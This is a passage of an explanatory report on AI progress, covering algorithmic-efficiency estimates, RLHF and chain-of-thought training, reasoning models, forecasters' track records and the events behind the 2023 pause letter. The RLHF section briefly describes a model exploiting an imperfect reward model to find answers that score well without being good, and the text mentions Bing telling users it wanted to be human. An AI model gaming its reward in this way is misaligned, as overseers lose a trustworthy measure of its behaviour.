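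The figure of 3,360 is rough. None of the models in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters, so a small error in the measured slope becomes a large error when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because the gap widened within the experiments.

A fourth estimate comes from the benchmark scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho and colleagues first looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of the same generation share data and methods, so the differences between them show what compute does by itself. On average, multiplying compute by e raised a model's capability score by 0.168. The leading models' scores rose by 0.297 a year more than their growing compute could explain. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each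 year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Using one generation at a time gives 5, 4 or 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 (no progress) to 50.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | Training newer image networks to AlexNet's level | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | A formula fitted to 231 language models | 2.7× (1.8–6.4×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small language models, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× |
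| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores compared with training compute | 6× (1–50×) |

The estimates differ partly because the methods measure different things. The 2024 study deliberately left out post-training. The estimate of 6 includes it because benchmark scores describe finished models. The best guess seems to be a yearly gain of 2 to 3 times for training a text predictor at large scale, and higher for finished assistants.

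The exact rate of improvement matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. One condition is that each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles efficiency, since otherwise each advance takes more research effort than it adds. Tadepalli pooled four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year and found that doubling effort raises efficiency 2.1-fold, just above the threshold. In the model, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether research keeps accelerating, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

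### What this means for small developers

If the largest gains from better algorithms appear only at large scale, the headline numbers are much too high for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the improvement at 10¹⁶ FLOP over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from ten years of Moore's law. Small developers are also badly placed to discover an advance like the transformer, because its advantage might look small in any experiment they could run.

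Recent data on finished models is more encouraging for them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the field made models 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. The compute needed for a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold among major developers and close to 8,000-fold with small developers included.

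These results do not necessarily conflict with the experiments on small transformers. Mertens and colleagues measured exam scores instead of loss, so their figures include the benefits of post-training, carefully chosen data and training on the output of larger models. A small developer can use all three methods, though the last requires someone else to have built the larger model.

Some companies also use compute much more efficiently than others. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as the typical small developer, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

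Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. That share depends on rough estimates of the compute behind closed models such as GPT-4.5, but the general pattern is plausible. A small developer can cheaply match what the leaders did a year or two ago, which is a problem for laws that rely on a fixed compute threshold, but taking the lead still requires an enormous number of chips.

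### How to divide the credit

Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study that scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in text prediction, and algorithms for 5% to 40%. Scale's share was especially large when developers were racing to build bigger transformers. More parameters and data account for about 93% of the improvement between an early transformer language model in 2018 and GPT-3.

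A simple calculation gives algorithms a larger share. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, algorithms contribute 40% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Their share is 33% with the lowest recent estimate of efficiency growth, 2.1-fold a year, and 54% with the highest, 6-fold.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress cannot be divided exactly between better algorithms and more computing power. A developer who had kept using LSTMs would have gained less from each additional chip, and one who had adopted the transformer without buying more chips would have missed most of its advantage. Doing both produces a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, and there is no correct way to divide the extra gain between them.

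Their results also show how much the measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. Sending each token through only part of the network, as some newer models do, makes a transformer about twice as efficient at any size. If developers apply this method to bigger models every year, efficiency keeps rising by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but compared with an ordinary transformer it doubles once and then stops rising.

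### Prompting with examples

To turn a better text predictor into a useful product, people had to find a way to get it to do what they wanted. With GPT-3 they did this through the prompt, the text a user gives the model to continue. Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained only an instruction (zero-shot), 68.0% with one example (one-shot) and 71.2% with many (few-shot). The few-shot score matched or beat those of systems trained specially for the quiz that also could not look anything up.

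The sample questions in GPT-3's prompt probably showed it what sort of answer should come next, since a few examples cannot have taught it the answers to different questions. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones did. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training.

Prompting was still awkward, because a text predictor may continue an instruction instead of following it. OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead produced three more story ideas, none of them about a frog. This was a sensible prediction, because a web page with one writing assignment often contains several.

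### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Researchers had first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 with help from about 40 contractors and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

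Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

Good answers are slow to write, and it is much quicker to say which of two answers is better. In the next stage, contractors therefore ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. Its loss for each pair is

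−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where σ is the same function as in METR's and Epoch AI's formulas. It turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 points for the preferred answer makes the probability 88% and the loss only 0.13, but a lead of 2 points for the rejected answer makes the loss 2.13. Training reduces the loss by moving the scores of the two answers apart in the right direction.

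The final stage was reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. For each answer, the quantity to maximise was roughly

r − β log(p_new / p_old).

Here p_new is the probability the current model assigns to the answer, p_old is the probability the model assigned to it after the imitation stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, training could find odd answers that score well only because the reward model imperfectly copies human judgment. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension.

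Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the text provided, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final round of InstructGPT's training took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

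Ouyang and colleagues tested whether people preferred InstructGPT simply because it had learned the tastes of the contractors who judged it. They hired other contractors who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred it by a similar margin. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT's answers to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

People's preference for a model's answers does not show that the model knows more, however. The larger InstructGPT model still did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests, and nobody showed that the small one knew more than a model 100 times its size. RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities much easier to use. It did little to make the model question false premises. For example, when someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT suggested several possible reasons.

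ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with a similar method, showed how much this ease of use was worth to the public.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, showed that existing models gave better answers, without further training, when each example in the prompt included the working as well as the answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria had left after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. When the prompt gave only the answer to Roger's problem, 11, the model incorrectly answered 27. When the prompt also explained that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

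Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The largest PaLM beat a version of GPT-3 that had been trained specifically for the test. The method worked only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical explanations and did worse than when they answered directly.

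A transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so a longer answer gives it more computation to spend on a hard problem. That is only part of why writing out the steps helps. When the researchers had models write a row of dots before answering, which adds computation without any content, scores hardly changed. Putting the steps after the answer did not help either. The model apparently needs to write down intermediate results so it can use them to calculate the next step.

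Of 50 correct answers from one of Google's models, 48 had correct written steps and two were right by chance. Of 50 wrong answers, nearly half had reasoning that was almost right, with an arithmetic error or a missing step. This suggested that making the reasoning more reliable could improve results further.

### Reasoning models

The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 took this further by training the model to work step by step. Usually, a model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a computer checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This check replaces the human judgments used in RLHF wherever an answer is clearly right or wrong. After enough training, the model writes long chains of reasoning without examples in the prompt and often corrects its own mistakes.

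On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and its reasoning model o1 scores 2.28, a difference equal to nearly a year of progress at the average rate. Even o1-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5 (2.16 against 2.09), which was one of the largest models anyone had trained. Every model that set a new record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

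However, when Ho and colleagues used a computer search to find when progress sped up, the result was spring 2024, several months before the first reasoning model came out. The search is not very precise, and in simulations with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time. Reasoning models probably explain most of the faster progress since then, but something else may have contributed.

Reasoning models also cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as using about 10 times the training compute would have, but the company pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model. Reasoning therefore moves part of the cost from training to use. This can be worthwhile for a company with spare chips and a hard problem, because the model can think for longer on the few questions that need it.

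### Progress without larger training runs

A model's abilities can therefore rise, or become visible, long after the expensive part of its training has ended. PaLM could solve many school mathematics problems before anyone wrote the eight worked examples, but testers who asked for the answer directly would have concluded that it could not. A test of a new model shows the least it can do, because later users may find methods that the testers did not try. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that improvements increasingly came from post-training and from letting models use more compute as they answer, although larger training runs still helped.

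Better algorithms could weaken the effect of proposals to slow AI by limiting the size of training runs. In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues estimated that if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5), compared with the actual 0.55. On that estimate, which is very uncertain, a cap on training compute would slow progress by a little under half.

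Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such a cap would have a stronger effect. If the best new algorithms help only in ever larger models, a limit on compute also limits what developers gain from algorithms and makes the good ones harder to recognise. The evidence from post-training is mixed. Human feedback improved models of every size that OpenAI tried, including one with 1.3 billion parameters, but chain-of-thought prompting did not help models until they were nearly 100 times that size.

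## What forecasters expected and what happened

Most AI researchers and professional forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, and their biggest errors were in mathematics. But many of the best-known predictions about driverless cars and jobs were too optimistic. The most accurate forecasters usually extended trends in scale or test scores, though that method has also failed at times.

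### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds that a machine would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led the best-known surveys since then, which use a more demanding milestone. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, and again in 2023 with researchers from six conferences and journals. The team instead asked some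 respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of machines doing every task better | Even odds of machines being able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The 2022 sample size comes from Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who published the journal version of the 2023 results.)

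To get these dates, the researchers asked each person for three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The averaging can hide a lot of disagreement. If half the respondents were sure of 2035 and the other half were sure of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for the 65 years in between. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

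The date by which forecasters expected machines to do every task better than humans moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3. Between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years closer. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) found no sign that the wider pool of respondents caused the shift. They also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and those dates moved only one year closer on average, with 11 moving further away. The large shift was in answers to the vaguest question, which suggests that it came more from a change in general outlook than from new estimates of what machines could do.

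The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents expected machines to do every task better than people 69 years before they could do every occupation, although the first ability should imply the second. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. For the task question, half the respondents were asked when the chance would reach 50%, and their answers came to 17 years, or 2040. The other half were asked for the chance by fixed years, and their answers came to 34 years, or 2057. Answers also varied by where respondents had studied, and in 2016 those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected to wait 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America.

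I would not plan anything around the year 2047, then.

The change between surveys is better evidence because the wording stayed the same. Even the longer 2023 estimate, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his group set up a contest for forecasts that could be checked much sooner than those for 2047. They asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The hardest was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions that require a worked-out answer instead of a multiple-choice one. The best system at the time scored 6.9%, and most people would get less than half right.

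The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than expected. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tested image recognition on pictures altered to fool it.

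The miss on MATH was partly due to timing, but the miss on MMLU was not. Google published the 50.3% result on MATH, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasts would have been too high.

The forecasters had in effect assumed steady progress along the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index. On such a curve, steady progress means that ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score, rises by the same amount each year. Going from 6.9% to 12.7% is a rise of 0.67. Repeating that rise gives 22%, 36% and 52% for the next three years, and the forecasters had predicted 21%, 31% and 52%. Minerva raised the score from 6.9% to 50.3%, a rise of 2.61, or nearly four years' worth at once. The record then reached 69.6% by June 2023, a rise of 0.82, which is not far from the pace the forecasters had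 assumed.

The contest software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which might explain part of the miss on MMLU but cannot explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. The group thought there was only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly bold in 2021, and suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. The evidence for that is thin, since few researchers had written down their forecasts, but when the group first released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

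### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the rest were mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting in stages, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

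According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that discussion would bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, but it didn't. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

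| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on fast progress in language models, so they are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

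Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts seem to have expected faster progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

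The institute also found practically no connection between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Those who predicted the MATH score well were about as worried about human extinction as those who predicted it badly. The results therefore do not settle which group was right about the danger.

### Forecasters who came closer

After the 2022 forecasts proved wrong, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. For MATH, he estimated how much several likely changes would raise scores, including larger models, more training on mathematical text and better step-by-step reasoning. For MMLU, he expected improvement to come mainly from scale.

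The forecast did well. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the forecast's 41st percentile and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU at its 66th, where the 50th would mean the median was exactly right. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. At one point their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

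Two questions are a small sample, and Steinhardt had just seen how easy it was to underestimate progress. The reasoning also left out that larger models usually train on more text. But the causes it gave were mostly right, which is better evidence of skill than a forecast that was accurate by luck.

Simple extrapolation did well in the tournament too. Individual participants could not beat a formula that extended each existing trend, partly because many of the quantities change slowly. Such a formula is accurate only while the trend continues, though, and the very fast growth in training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018 did not last.

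### Driverless cars and radiologists

In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, but its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin with an employee on board. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 and was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025. The technology arrived years late and only in certain cities. AI researchers had been more cautious than the car companies. In the 2016 survey, they gave even odds that AI would be able to drive a truck as well as a person by 2027.

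The best-known failed prediction about jobs came from Geoffrey Hinton, a member of the Toronto team that built AlexNet. He said at a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals adopted software that reads scans but kept hiring radiologists, and American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had stated the prediction too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, but that he still thought the direction was right.

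AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September and counted four as wrong. Besides Hinton's, the wrong predictions were Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so the one-in-five success rate probably understates how accurate experts are in general.

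### Why experts missed in both directions

A benchmark record is the best result anyone has published, so one team's success can push it past a forecast even if hundreds of other teams fail. In 2021 the only results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting. A forecaster who considered only the methods known at the time was bound to predict too low a score, because new methods could only raise the record.

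A driverless car has the opposite problem, because its worst performance matters most. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a perfect demonstration, or a thousand miles of perfect driving, is little evidence that a driverless car is as safe. People who judged the cars by their demonstrations were too optimistic. Judging language models by their failures was a similar mistake, and it made people too pessimistic.

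Jobs also involve more than the task AI is good at. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, and a hospital needs regulators and insurers to accept any replacement. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right about how well AI will read scans and still be completely wrong about whether it will replace radiologists.

Low scores are also misleading because small gains can represent a lot of progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another will greatly underestimate scores within a few years.

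### Geoffrey Hinton's change of view

Hinton, who had expected too much of AI in radiology, decided in 2023 that he had underestimated AI overall. He had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but he now predicted 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google, where he had worked for a decade, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

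Hinton explained his reasons in interviews that spring. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any one person knows. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain. Identical copies of a model can also learn from different data and then share what they have learned by exchanging weights, which is faster than people teaching each other in words.

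The argument from GPT-4's knowledge is weaker than it looks, because such models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Hinton answered that a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, much as a person can. The argument about copies does not depend on this comparison and seems stronger.

People took Hinton's warning seriously because he had believed in neural networks when most researchers had given up on them, and because he was criticising his own life's work. He signed one of that spring's public statements about AI risk. But he had a poor record of predicting dates. His change of mind is good evidence that the progress surprised even the people who knew the technology best, but not that his forecast of 5 to 20 years was right.

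Similar surprises were still prompting warnings three years later. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for tools to control the speed of AI development. One of them, Stephanie Chan, wrote that she was surprised every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions.

### Forecasts for 2025

By 2025 some forecasters had caught up with the pace of AI progress. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of all respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, much sooner than the typical researcher did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the respondents' median forecasts with the actual results.

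| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
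| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Some respondents also knew that OpenAI's new o3 model had just scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.)

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so accuracy on one-year forecasts is little help in judging whose ten-year forecasts are right.

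Revenue was nearly twice what these forecasters had estimated, though they were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone. This contradicts the popular idea that enthusiasts overestimate AI's practical effects. Their starting figure was a few months out of date, which explains some of the miss, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year. They did overestimate how much the public would worry.

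### Surprises in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that the most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%. According to Todd, AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect this until about 2054.

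In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the problems, on the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, found with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day.

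The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many users do not update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Bettors then raised the odds that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz considered 5% too low but called the jump an overreaction.

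Forecasts of more ordinary measures were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd's forecast of a 32% FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 was higher than most, but the score had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters did, however, correctly expect little effect on employment or total output by now.

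Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that company heads had been only slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that many readers thought wildly fast, has been among the more accurate forecasts, and events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. Todd had publicly argued for fast progress and was partly evaluating his own work, but most of these numbers are easy to check.

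### Current predictions of human-level AI

Experts' forecasts for advanced AI still differ by decades. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and if so expected it in 2050. AGI here meant a system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI programming had improved faster than expected.

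The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, went further in October and predicted "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether the prediction came true. The report does grade its past predictions, and of its ten for the previous year it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

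Wording remains a problem even for careful surveys. The institute originally reported that experts gave its fastest scenario for 2030 a 23% chance. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description of events. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and its summary, *Introducing LEAP*.

AI systems may soon take over some of this forecasting. In 2022, when they were much worse at it than people, Steinhardt wondered whether they would improve as quickly as they had in mathematics. Four years later, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems were about level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It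 objects that the test has too many questions that a standard database can settle, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and too few that decision-makers actually ask.

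## How the gains led to the 2023 call for a pause

For most of the boom, people who worried about advanced AI asked for more safety research and hardly ever for slower progress. But in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, more than a thousand people, including some of the field's best-known researchers, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models. By the end of May, the heads of several leading companies had signed a warning about human extinction. No laboratory paused, but it had become normal for politicians to discuss slowing AI.

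### Early warnings

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had started the year before, published an open letter on AI research. The first 70 or so signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also signed, and the letter eventually had more than 11,000 signatories.

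The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describes the possible benefits of AI as huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. It recommends more research on safety because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter was easy to sign because it didn't require anyone to stop their work.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 was closer to a slowdown. The company released the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with 117 million parameters in February and ending with the full 1.5 billion in November, while outside partners looked for possible harms. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave a version half its size. Researchers on extremism got GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but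 OpenAI had found no strong evidence of real misuse by the time it published the full model.

MIT Technology Review reported a mixed response to the experiment. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group that includes OpenAI, called it useful, while other researchers argued that successful copies of GPT-2 had already made the secrecy pointless. OpenAI delayed only the release, and GPT-3 followed six months after the last stage. OpenAI had recognised from the start that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to the field that nobody could control research on them without slowing down AI as a whole.

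Few people in AI safety wanted to slow AI development on purpose. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, thought they were dismissing the idea too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she complained of a double standard. People eagerly took on the enormous task of making a superhuman machine safe, but they considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build one.

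Grace had heard many objections, including that careful developers might slow down and let reckless ones win, that worldwide agreement seemed impractical, and that the safety community could lose its friends inside AI companies by campaigning. Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, either.

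In the essay, Grace had no strong view on which measures to take and gave "probably" as a first guess on whether to try any. The essay came out on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT, but it grew out of many months of conversations, so some people in the field were already reconsidering whether to slow AI before ChatGPT's release.

### ChatGPT and the race to release rivals

ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December, according to figures collected by ITIF (2023), a technology think tank in Washington. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it reached 100 million monthly users in January. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based its estimate on an analytics firm's web traffic data, so the figure is approximate, but the site's average daily visitors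 more than doubled from December to January, to about 13 million.

ChatGPT's main abilities were not new, but a senator or a journalist could now type in a question and judge the answer personally.

Competitors reacted within weeks. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, the next day. Pringle (2023) recalls in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’* that Bing told people it wanted to be human, and that errors by Bard temporarily cut billions from the value of Google's parent company. To people who already feared a race, these problems looked like proof that companies would release systems before they were ready.

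On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft revealed that Bing had been running on it for weeks. The pause letter is dated 22 March.

### What the pause letter asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) after consulting experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Its central request was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

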